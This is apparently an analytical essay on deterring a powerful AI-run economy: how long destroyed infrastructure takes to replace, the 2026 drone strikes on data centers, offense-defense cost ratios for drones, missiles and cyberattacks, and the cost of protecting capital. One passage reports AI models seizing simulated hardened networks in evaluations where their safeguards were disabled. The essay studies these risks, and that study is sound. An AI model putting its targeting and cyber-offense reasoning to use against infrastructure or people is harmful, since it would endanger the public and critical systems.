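- Large power transformers, which are mostly made to order, commonly took two to four years to arrive.
- Large gas turbines, most of which come from three manufacturers, often had waiting lists of four years or more.
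- Advanced chip plants took about two years to build in Taiwan and three to four in the United States, and then needed time to reach full production.
- Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, took more than a year to deliver. One Dutch company, ASML, was the only supplier and shipped a few dozen a year.

Money does little to shorten these waits. The largest American technology companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centers, and they still wait for power equipment. A rich owner can outbid other buyers, but if an attack destroys thirty turbines and manufacturers can spare only ten a year, replacing them all takes three years, however much the owner pays.

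Destroying a small share of capital can cause a long delay if the rest depends on it. If capital doubles every year, an evenly spread attack that destroys 1 percent of it sets the owner back about five days. But suppose the lost 1 percent consists of the transformers that supply every site, and replacements take three years. The other 99 percent would sit idle for those three years, while a rival that doubles every year grows eightfold. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the owner could move transformers from less important sites, buy used ones or generate power next to the data center, much as German engineers designed around missing bearings.

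Delays also add up when one destroyed asset is needed to replace another. An owner who loses a chip plant can order new lithography machines while the building goes up. If the factory that makes those machines is gone too, it has to be rebuilt before it can make new ones. Rebuilding that factory might take four years, making the first machines another year, and installing and tuning them one more. The first chips would then take six years, even if everything else were ready in two.

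The US study of nuclear war contains a similar case, an attack on American oil refineries alone. According to Atomic Archive's text, restoring an adequate supply of fuel would take years, partly because the attack would kill many of the people who knew how to build and run refineries. An AI owner with copies of its software would keep that kind of expertise but would still have to wait for equipment.

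### Faster builders or fewer suppliers

Automation should shorten many of these times. Robots can work around the clock, and an owner could move its whole construction force to repairs, as Germany did with its 350,000 workers. Queues for transformers and turbines are long mainly because manufacturers have too few factories, and automated construction could build more. Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow implies that most equipment would arrive much sooner than it does now.

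Some steps in rebuilding are hard to speed up with automation. An advanced chip takes around three months to pass through hundreds of processing stages, and engineers need time to find out why a new plant makes faulty chips. If automation makes nine tenths of a ten-year job ten times faster but doesn't speed up the last tenth, the job still takes 1.9 years, and further automation of the same nine tenths can never bring it below one year.

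Rebuilding is slower, however, when production is concentrated. Germany had several oil plants to repair and could make bearings elsewhere, whereas the world has only one maker of the most advanced lithography machines. That company relies on specialized suppliers, such as the German optics firm Zeiss. Losing such a supplier would hold back everyone who needs new chips, including the town. It would also slow automation, since the robots that could rebuild the supplier need chips.

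The concentration of production seems likely to matter more than the speed of rebuilding at first, because an economy with few robots cannot quickly build a second lithography industry. As automated industry grows, an owner will be able to make more of its own equipment and spread it over more sites, and speed should then matter more.

An owner who sees the threat coming can also stockpile spare transformers and machine parts. Setting aside 1 percent of capital this way would delay growth by about five days, far less than the three-year wait for replacements it could avoid. But while manufacturers are sold out for years ahead, any spare turbine in a warehouse could have been powering a data center, so a growth maximizer would be most reluctant to hold spares when it would most need them.

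## What have the attacks on data centers in 2026 shown?

Before 2026, the evidence on how an AI economy might recover from an attack came mostly from bombed factories and cities. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. These attacks show that computing services recover quickly and the buildings much more slowly. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, because the attackers were already at war.

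### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, its drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone also came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company's account of structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

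AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones" and designs its services to keep running if one zone in a region fails. According to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*, the March attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole Bahrain region offline.

The outages disrupted some banks, but The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved to other regions before the April disruption. AWS had advised them to move after the first zone failed. In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

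Most customers therefore recovered long before the data centers did, since AWS had room for them in working data centers elsewhere. An AI developer might find it harder to move, because replacing a large training cluster could mean finding tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place, far more computing power than a bank's website needs. The AWS sites were mostly ordinary cloud facilities, so their customers probably recovered more easily than the company in the running example would.

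Iran also made threats. On March 31, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku*, it declared 18 American technology companies legitimate military targets, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. In April it released a video about Stargate UAE, a large AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi, that included a map of the site. If Iran meant these threats to stop American attacks, they failed. In July the Revolutionary Guards, an Iranian military force, announced that they had destroyed the Bahrain facility in retaliation for an American strike on an Iranian nuclear site.

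One likely reason for the failure is that Amazon, its customers and the Gulf states bore most of the loss, while the US government decided whether to keep fighting. In the running example, the company's owner both makes the decisions and owns the factories, so threatening the factories should be more likely to deter the owner.

In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. This is closer to a standard deterrent threat, because the other side can keep the data centers safe by not resuming the fighting. If the fighting doesn't resume, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was one of the reasons.

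### Russia and Ukraine

*Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (The Kyiv Independent) quotes a pro-war Russian blogger who described data centers as an informal red line between Russia and Ukraine until Russia crossed it in September 2026. Ukraine, at least, had made no confirmed major drone attack on a Russian data center in more than four years of war, according to *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). During 2026, though, both sides had been widening their attacks from energy sites and refineries to ports, ships and warehouses.

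On September 23, Russian drones twice hit an exhibition center in Kyiv that housed a data center. EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services* reports that the facility announced a complete shutdown on October 1 because of the damage. Russian strikes that week also cut off internet access for about 100,000 households and took some Ukrainian television channels off the air.

Ukraine retaliated in October. Its drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. On October 14 they hit a site that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo, and on October 18 they hit a data center serving the social network VKontakte. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first strikes, but The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike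 In Two Days* quotes him as saying, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion."

The strikes on Yandex stalled payments, taxi rides and online orders, and courts reportedly postponed hearings. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* reports that Yandex had run drills for losing one data center but was unprepared to lose three in four days. Planning for a single failure makes sense if the danger is accidents. If an accident closed each of three sites for one random week a year, all three would be closed in the same week about once in 2,700 years, but an attacker can choose to hit all three together.

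Yandex restored its services much faster than its buildings. The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), yet most services were working again by November 11. Full repairs could take up to six months, an estimate that assumes no new attacks, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026). An attacker who wanted to keep the sites closed would therefore have to strike them again, as the Allies did at Leuna. Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its customers' cloud data. According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), it lost the rest because equipment was severely damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform.

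### Chips, unfinished buildings and bots

The most valuable equipment at risk was three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. They run on Nvidia's A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations article predicted that the strikes would set back Russian AI. Satellite images showed serious damage to the data centers, and some observers assumed that fire and soot had ruined the chips.

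On October 26, however, Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, and it gave no date for restarting the machines. If its account is accurate, the machines survived better than the buildings, as at Schweinfurt. Chips are also easier to save than most industrial equipment, because their owner can move them by truck.

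Yandex's supercomputers had been falling behind for years before the strikes. The most powerful of them ranked 19th in the world in November 2021 and 101st in June 2026, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). An owner that cares about its position relative to others may therefore lose more from years without new chips than from a few months offline.

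Sberbank's site in Balakovo was a different kind of target because most of its capacity had not been built yet. Mediasat values the project at about $360 million and expects completion in 2027, while analysts cited by EMPR put the cost at about $1.4 billion, with completion by 2030 and a first phase already running. Russian state media had reported that the site would host the country's biggest supercomputer. Sberbank said its services were operating normally, although users reported outages. Attacking an unfinished site does little harm to current customers but can prevent future growth. Of all the targets in 2026, the Balakovo site comes closest to what a growth maximizer would mind losing, but in mid-October it was still unclear whether the strike would delay the project.

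The strikes disrupted Yandex, but they seem to have affected Russian bots less than Ukraine may have expected. Zelensky suggested that they had reduced the bots' activity on social media, and automated traffic from Russia did drop sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches* reports an analysis by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, showing that much of the lost traffic came from search engines indexing web pages. Russian bots aimed at gambling accounts made 167.7 million requests before the drop and 170.1 million after it, because their operators had switched to other cloud companies. Automated posts, replies and likes on one social platform fell by only 5.7 percent.

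Cloudflare sees only the traffic on its own network and did not completely rule out an effect on social media campaigns. Its figures still make Zelensky's suggestion unlikely. They also show a weakness in threatening data centers, since an owner who can rent computers from someone else may be barely affected by losing its own.

### Why retaliation did not end the exchange

Within ten days Ukraine had gone from attacking Yandex to attacking a bank and a social network. Russia also attacked again on December 2, when its drones hit a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, as CNews reports in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The Russian defense ministry justified the strike by claiming that Ukraine's armed forces used the site to process intelligence and satellite images.

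The CNews article lists several Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers in September and early October, but then none until December 2. If the list is complete, losing the Yandex sites may have made Russia more cautious for a few weeks, or Russia may have preferred other targets, such as the logistics center in Odesa that it hit in late November.

It is also unclear why Ukraine's ability to retaliate did not deter Russia in the first place. Tetiana Trach, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told The Kyiv Independent that Russian data centers appeared more vulnerable than Ukrainian ones and that Russia seemed willing to accept the risk. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, thought the Russians had not expected the response to go so far so fast.

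These explanations have different implications for the town. If Trach is right, Russia understood the likely loss and judged the attacks worthwhile, so only the threat of a larger loss could have deterred it. If Bendett is right, Russia underestimated either the chance of retaliation or the damage, and a clear and believable warning in September might have helped. Zelensky spoke of responding in kind only after Ukraine had hit Yandex.

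### The effect on investment

The attacks also made new data centers more expensive to build and own, even in places that escaped damage. In September, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the UAE would probably spread a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across a network of sites around the country instead of building it on a single ten-square-mile site. The project's first phase is the $30 billion Stargate UAE. Officials were considering putting some sites underground or inside mountains, and adding blast-resistant concrete and defenses against drones and missiles.

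G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned. People briefed on the project expected construction of the first phase to continue with some extra protection. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* exaggerates the same news into a victory for Iran. Iran's attacks on Amazon had made its threat against Stargate UAE believable enough to affect the design of a much larger project, but the UAE was still going ahead with it.

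Owners who insure their data centers pay for the risk of an attack every year, whether or not one happens. The Council on Foreign Relations article mentions the rising cost of insuring data centers in the Middle East. If insurers thought a hypothetical $30 billion cluster had a 2 percent chance of being destroyed each year, they would have to charge at least $600 million a year to break even.

Yandex moved some of the risk to its customers by adding a clause to its user agreement immediately after the second strike. The clause excludes liability for outages caused by drones and other military action, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*. Some Russian companies began looking for data centers abroad. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports growing interest in Kazakhstan and cites industry sources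 who said some companies had already started to move. Russia's rules on keeping data in the country had made it harder to back up data abroad, whereas Ukraine already stored critical data in allied countries.

Over time, precautions like these could set an owner back more than the attack did. If an owner's capital doubles every year, a strike that destroys 11 percent of it, spread evenly, sets the owner back about two months. If dispersal and protection then add 20 percent to the cost of everything the owner builds, each dollar buys a sixth less and growth slows by a sixth, so the owner falls another two months behind every year.

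Such a cost would deter expansion only if peaceful owners paid less, for example because insurers charged more to cover companies that threatened their neighbors.

Precautions taken after an attack also weaken later threats. After the October strikes, Yandex switched on backups by default for new virtual machines and opened an additional zone at an undisclosed location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A second round of strikes on the same scale would probably destroy less data. The town faces the same problem, because any attack it carries out to prove it is serious will show the company where it needs protection.

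### Attacks that never happened

The number of attacks is weak evidence of how often deterrence works, because a successful threat leaves no incident to count. If ten governments considered bombing a rival's data centers and fear of retaliation stopped nine of them, the news would report only the one attack.

The long period before September 2026 may have been one of these successes. If the red line existed, fear of retaliation may have protected large data centers for years while the two countries attacked each other's energy supplies. But each side may have attacked the targets it valued most first, then turned to data centers when those attacks did not win the war. According to The Kyiv Independent, Trach believes that Russia was looking for new ways to apply pressure after its offensives in 2026 failed.

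The war also left Russia with less to gain from restraint. Ukrainian drones were already hitting its refineries and warehouses, so sparing Ukraine's data centers would not have made Russia safe. An owner still at peace with its neighbors has more to lose by attacking, so a threat of retaliation might restrain it even though similar threats failed in 2026.

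## Is it cheaper to destroy capital than to protect it?

The town is poorer than the company, so it can afford a deterrent only if damaging the company's factories costs much less than protecting them. The relative cost depends partly on whether the attacker wants to seize, disable or destroy a factory, because defenses against one may do little against another.

### Seizing, disabling and destroying

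An attacker who wants to seize a chip plant has to send a large force, defeat the guards, hold the site and keep delicate equipment working. The defender can wreck that equipment before giving it up. An attacker can instead disable the plant for a while, for example by cutting its power or corrupting its software. Destroying the plant means damaging it beyond repair, and the machines used in the attack don't have to survive.

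Suppose 100 drones attack a data center and the defenders shoot down 95. If the other five hit the transformers, the data center could be out of action for years, even though the defenders still hold the site. An invasion force that lost 95 percent of its strength would have failed to take it.

The town would benefit if capital were hard to seize and easy to destroy. The company wants to seize the valley with its water still usable, while the town only has to disable or destroy factories in return. The company would then gain little from aggression, and the town could retaliate at little expense. However, the company could also threaten to destroy what it cannot seize, including the town's people.

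*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* distinguishes how destructive weapons are from how easy conquest is. It replies to an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, who found the lack of a long-run trend in death rates from war somewhat reassuring. Death rates are a poor measure of how easily attackers win, because strong defenses can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. The reply adds that a brief advantage is enough for an attacker who can use it to remove an opponent permanently, so an average over several centuries offers little reassurance against such an attack.

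### Measuring the balance

The offense-defense balance describes how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given degree of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define it with a function that gives the attacker's expected success:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests and *S* is whatever measure of success suits the case, such as territory taken or the number of missiles that hit. The ratio-for-success compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of expected success, *S*\*:

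*R*(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*}

If the company spends $60 million on protection and the town would need at least $20 million to destroy half the company's factories, the ratio of protection spending to the minimum cost of attack is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The ratio depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve, so it could be 3 for destroying half the factories and one third for seizing them.

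Older definitions treated the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, it would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's version, the ratio can change as the defender spends more. This matters for an automated economy, which could multiply the weapons on both sides within a few years.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

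Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a simple model of an invasion. A front has ten points where an attack might come, and at most one unit of force fits at each point. Each unit of defenders cancels two units of attackers. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its force evenly, while the attacker packs as much force as it can into a few points. With equal forces, the model gives these results:

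| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When both forces are small, the defenders are spread thinly across every point, and the attacker benefits from choosing where to concentrate. As both forces grow, the attacker fills one point after another and has to spread out too, while the defenders increase at every point. Once each point has half a unit of defenders, they stop all the attackers.

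France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts on its eastern border, left a gap along the Belgian border, which Germany exploited in 1940. France seems to have left the gap partly because of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defense would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

They expect the same pattern wherever four conditions hold. First, full protection of any one point stops nearly every attack there. Second, a rich enough defender can fully protect every point. Third, when the defender spends less, the attacker can reach some thinly protected points. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point fails overall, but success at even one point does real harm.

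Software fits these conditions fairly well. Attackers look for "zero days", flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose the company's systems contain ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the company finds one flaw, the town needs about 1.1 units to expect to find one zero day. If the company finds five, the town needs two units, so the company has put in 2.5 times as much effort as the town and is still vulnerable. If the company finds nine, the town needs ten units. The ratio-for-success rises from 0.9 to 2.5 and then falls back to 0.9.

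This calculation assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If highly optimized tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because it can repair whatever the attacker would have found. This could matter a great deal when everyone has equally good AI, since the company's AI might find most of the flaws that the town's AI could use. The company would still have to find flaws faster than its new software introduced them.

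### Why missiles may be different

Missile defense probably breaks the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula in which an attacker launches *A* missiles, the defender launches *D* interceptors and shares them equally among the missiles, each interceptor has a chance *P* of hitting its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance *Q* of hitting the target:

E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

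If each interceptor works 70 percent of the time and the defender fires two at each missile, 9 percent of the missiles get through on average. If all of those hit their target, an attack with 100 missiles scores about nine hits and an attack with 1,000 scores about 90. A data center that takes ten hits to destroy would therefore probably survive the smaller attack, but if both sides had ten times as many missiles and interceptors, it would almost certainly be destroyed.

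Interceptors could reverse this only if they filled the air around the target so densely that nothing got past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because so many interceptors would get in one another's way and sometimes collide. They think defensive drones have a better chance. A drone can hover, coordinate with others and attack several incoming drones in turn, so a big enough swarm might close every gap, though they consider this far from certain.

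The missile result is less discouraging for a growing company than for a single data center. If the company also has ten times as many sites, 90 hits damage the same share of them as nine did before. More missiles favor the attacker when the target stays the same size, which may be true of a scarce supplier or a single large chip plant.

### What drones and interceptors cost

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel a unit of the other side's military spending. For drones, it depends mostly on what the defender fires. Rough public estimates for 2025 and 2026 are:

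| Weapon | Approximate unit price |
|---|---|
| Long-range attack drone of the Iranian Shahed type | $20,000 to $70,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor missile | $4 million |
| Guided rocket adapted for use against drones | $25,000 to $40,000 |
| Small Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 to $5,000 |

A defender that fires two Patriot missiles at a $35,000 drone spends about 230 times as much as the attacker. If it uses interceptor drones that cost $2,500 each and miss half the time, it spends an average of $5,000 for each drone it brings down, a seventh of the attacker's cost. Interceptor drones also need radar and, for now, they usually need trained crews. They cannot stop ballistic missiles, which still require expensive interceptors.

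Cheap interceptors also have a short range, so each site needs its own, which gives the advantage back to an attacker who can choose the target. Suppose the company has 100 data centers worth $1 billion each, and the town can send 200 drones, costing $7 million in total, against any one of them. Each site needs about 400 interceptors, costing $1 million in total, so protecting every site costs $100 million. The company has to spend about 14 times as much as the town, even though each interception is cheap.

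But $100 million is only 0.1 percent of what the data centers are worth, so protecting them is still a bargain for the company even if it spends 14 times as much as the town. To make protection a burden, the town would need far more drones. Buying 20,000 for $700 million would force the company to spend $10 billion on interceptors, a tenth of the data centers' value. A deterrent based on drones alone is therefore cheap for the town to start but expensive to maintain if the owner keeps adding defenses.

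### What cyberattacks cost

The best-known cyberattack on machinery suggests that the town would not do better with software, even though it can copy software for almost nothing. In that attack, the United States and Israel used a computer worm called Stuxnet to sabotage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, concluded in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. It delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months.

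Most of the money spent on Stuxnet went to intelligence. To damage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers ran them, and engineers often pass on such knowledge in person without writing it down. On both sides, most of the cost was skilled labor rather than technology. Slayton also notes that both sides valued Iran's program far more than what they spent on Stuxnet, so a high cost need not discourage a determined attacker.

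AI makes skilled labor cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

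The conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion. The testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without breaking through the machines on the edge of the network, though they had no login credentials. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, and the models only had to recover one administrator's scrambled password.

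The result is still a large advance. In the spring of 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that when models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in the top category. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent.

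The $168 isn't directly comparable with the cost of Stuxnet, because the Astra models gained control of computers but damaged no machinery, and Slayton argues that physical damage is where attackers' costs rise. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this step too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten tries. A simulation is unlikely to contain much of the unwritten knowledge that made Stuxnet expensive, but an automated factory may not have much of it either. If AI runs the machines, most of its information about them is in software and records, which an intruder could copy.

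### What attackers actually exploit

Real-world attacks look less sophisticated than the AISI test. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked passwords, default passwords and badly configured systems among these weaknesses. The NCSC thinks AI has not made established security practice obsolete, but leaves less room for error to organizations that neglect the basics. It therefore advised putting basic security first while defenses that use AI mature.

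This is compatible with the AISI result because the attackers are different. Criminals who want money can move on when they meet a well-protected company. A town that wants to deter one particular company has to attack that company, whose owner would have every reason to follow good practice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the December test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also saw no evidence that the models could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

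A cyberattack can cost a company a lot of money even if no machine breaks. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover suffered more than $260 million in direct losses from an attack in 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, and the damage spread to its suppliers. Such losses usually end when the victim restores its systems, whereas a burned-out chip plant could take years to replace. The town could also lose its access to a network when the owner fixes the flaw it relied on. The NCSC advises organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, so the town would have to keep finding new flaws to maintain its threat.

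No single ratio can summarize the relative costs of attack and defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and finds that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. Earlier work by Lohn and colleagues found cost estimates for offensive operations that differed by six orders of magnitude. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusions that AI has made it much cheaper to break into networks and that cyberattacks seem more useful for disabling capital than for destroying it.

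### What protection costs in growth

An owner can also accept that some attacks will succeed and arrange its capital so that they do less harm. Every such measure uses resources that could have gone into growth. If an owner's capital doubles every year, a 10 percent rise in construction costs puts it about 33 days further behind each year, compared with two months for the 20 percent rise in the earlier example.

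The table applies the same calculation to five kinds of protection. The costs are illustrative assumptions, except for dispersal, whose cost comes from an engineering rule explained below.

| Measure | What it protects | What stays exposed | Assumed cost | Growth lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Most sites, if one is hit | Shared suppliers and power lines | 32% on construction | 2.9 months |
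| Hardening | Equipment inside a site | Connections outside it | 10% on construction | 33 days |
| Concealment | Sites the attacker can't find | Anything the attacker does find | 5% on construction | 17 days |
| Spare capacity | Continued production | The spares, if the attacker reaches them | 10% of capital idle | 37 days |
| Backups | Software, designs and data | All physical capital | 0.1% on construction | 9 hours |

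Dispersal is expensive where large plants are more efficient. According to a rule of thumb in chemical engineering, a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so two half-size plants cost about 32 percent more than one full-size plant. Data centers consist of many identical machines, so splitting them up should cost less, although a large training run works best when its chips are close together. Dispersal can also make sites easier to seize. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, a defender facing an attacker of equal size needs twice as many troops to prevent a breakthrough on a front with 20 points as on a front with ten.

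Hardening includes concrete walls, underground halls and air defenses. It can force an attacker to use larger or more accurate weapons, but a bunker full of chips still needs electricity, cooling and data from outside. An owner can also protect a factory against cyberattack, for example by disconnecting it from the internet, but this makes it harder for the owner's AI to coordinate the factory with the rest of the business.

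Concealment works best for small things. A data center that uses a gigawatt of electricity gives off about a gigawatt of heat, which satellites can detect, and its power lines are hard to hide. An owner may be able to hide a warehouse of spare transformers or a stored copy of its AI. A defender could also use dummy factories to make an attacker waste weapons, much as Allied deception before the 1944 Normandy landings forced Germany to spread its troops among several possible landing sites. The NCSC recommends planting false credentials as digital decoys. No legitimate user would use them, so any attempt to do so gives early warning of an attack, and they take up the attacker's time.

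Spare capacity keeps production going while the owner repairs the damage. Holding a small reserve of parts that take years to replace slows growth only a little, but keeping a tenth of everything idle slows it much more and protects little if the attacker can hit the spares too.

Backups protect an AI against destruction, and they are so cheap that even an owner obsessed with growth should keep them. Their main drawback is that each extra copy increases the risk of theft. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, an owner with ten copies has nearly a 10 percent chance of losing at least one to theft that year.

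Whether a protective measure is worth the delay it causes depends on the risk. If the owner faces a 10 percent chance each year of losing half its capital, its average loss is a tenth of a doubling, or about 37 days of growth a year. Hardening that delays growth by 33 days is worthwhile only if it removes at least nine tenths of that risk. An impatient owner in a race with rivals might skip protection and stay vulnerable. A patient owner with no rivals loses almost nothing by slowing down, so it can adopt every measure in the table, and its capital would then be the hardest to destroy.

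### Offense and defense in space

If growth continues beyond Earth, distance could again change whether it is cheaper to destroy capital than to protect it, but any claim about war between stars is conjecture.

Some people who think about the far future expect whoever reaches a star system first to have the advantage. An attacker would have to carry its weapons across several light-years, while the defender could draw on the whole system. If settlers arrive 50 years before a rival and double their capital every two years, they have time for 25 doublings, which would multiply their initial capital by about 33 million. They might run short of materials or sunlight before then, but the rival would still have to fight an industrial economy using only what its ships could carry. If this is right, a human-centered principal that reached a system first could hold it against a much richer owner.

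Seizing a star system takes much more fuel than striking it, because an attacker that wants to take it over has to slow down on arrival. If a rocket needs a launch mass of ten tons to bring one ton up to cruising speed, it needs 100 tons to bring that ton up to speed and then stop it with the same kind of engine. An attacker that only wants to destroy something doesn't need to brake, and the speed itself does the damage. At a tenth of the speed of light, one kilogram carries as much energy as about 108,000 tons of TNT, roughly seven times the Hiroshima bomb.

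The most efficient structures in space might also be vulnerable. To collect as much starlight as possible with a given amount of material, an owner would spread the material into enormous, very thin collectors. Armor would use up material that could have gone into more collectors, just as hardening slows growth on Earth. But a fast pellet might leave only a small hole in a thin sheet, and millions of separate collectors would already be dispersed. An attacker might do better to hit the fewer, denser places where the owner kept its computers and factories.

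Even a distant defender gets little warning if the weapon is fast enough. A weapon launched from ten light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100 years to arrive, and the defender could see the launch 90 years before impact. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the defender could see the launch only about 37 days before impact.

It may therefore be possible to ruin a settled system that nobody could conquer. This might benefit no one, since the attacker would gain no energy or materials and would use up some of its own. An owner that cared only about its share might attack anyway, because a rival's loss would raise that share. Owners who wanted to use the resources would have good reason to agree not to ruin them, but if they lived ten light-years apart, neither would learn that the other had broken the agreement until at least ten years after the attack was launched.

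## Can each side hurt the other equally?

Suppose the town and the company each own 1,000 identical attack drones, and neither can stop the other's. The company sends its drones against houses and clinics, and the town sends its drones against robot factories and data centers. Each side loses buildings and equipment worth $1 billion. Two years later both have rebuilt, but 400 of the town's residents are dead. Equal weapons don't guarantee equal harm, and deterrence depends on how much each side values what the other can destroy.

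### What each side has exposed

The two sides' most valued assets differ in how widely they are spread and in how long they take to replace:

| Asset | Who minds most | How concentrated | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Humans | Spread over many towns and cities | Irreplaceable |
| Ecosystems | Humans | Mostly widespread, but some species live in only one place | Decades or centuries, if ever |
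| Homes and historic places | Humans | Widespread, but each is unique | Years for the buildings |
| Advanced chip plants and their suppliers | Owner | A few sites | Years |
| Data centers and robot factories | Owner | A moderate number of large sites | Months to years |
| AI software and designs | Owner | Copies can be anywhere | Hours, from a backup |

The owner can replace its losses more easily than the humans can, but its assets are concentrated in fewer places. With ordinary weapons, the owner would have to hit a great many places to kill a tenth of a large population. The humans could stop a much larger fraction of chip production by hitting a few plants.

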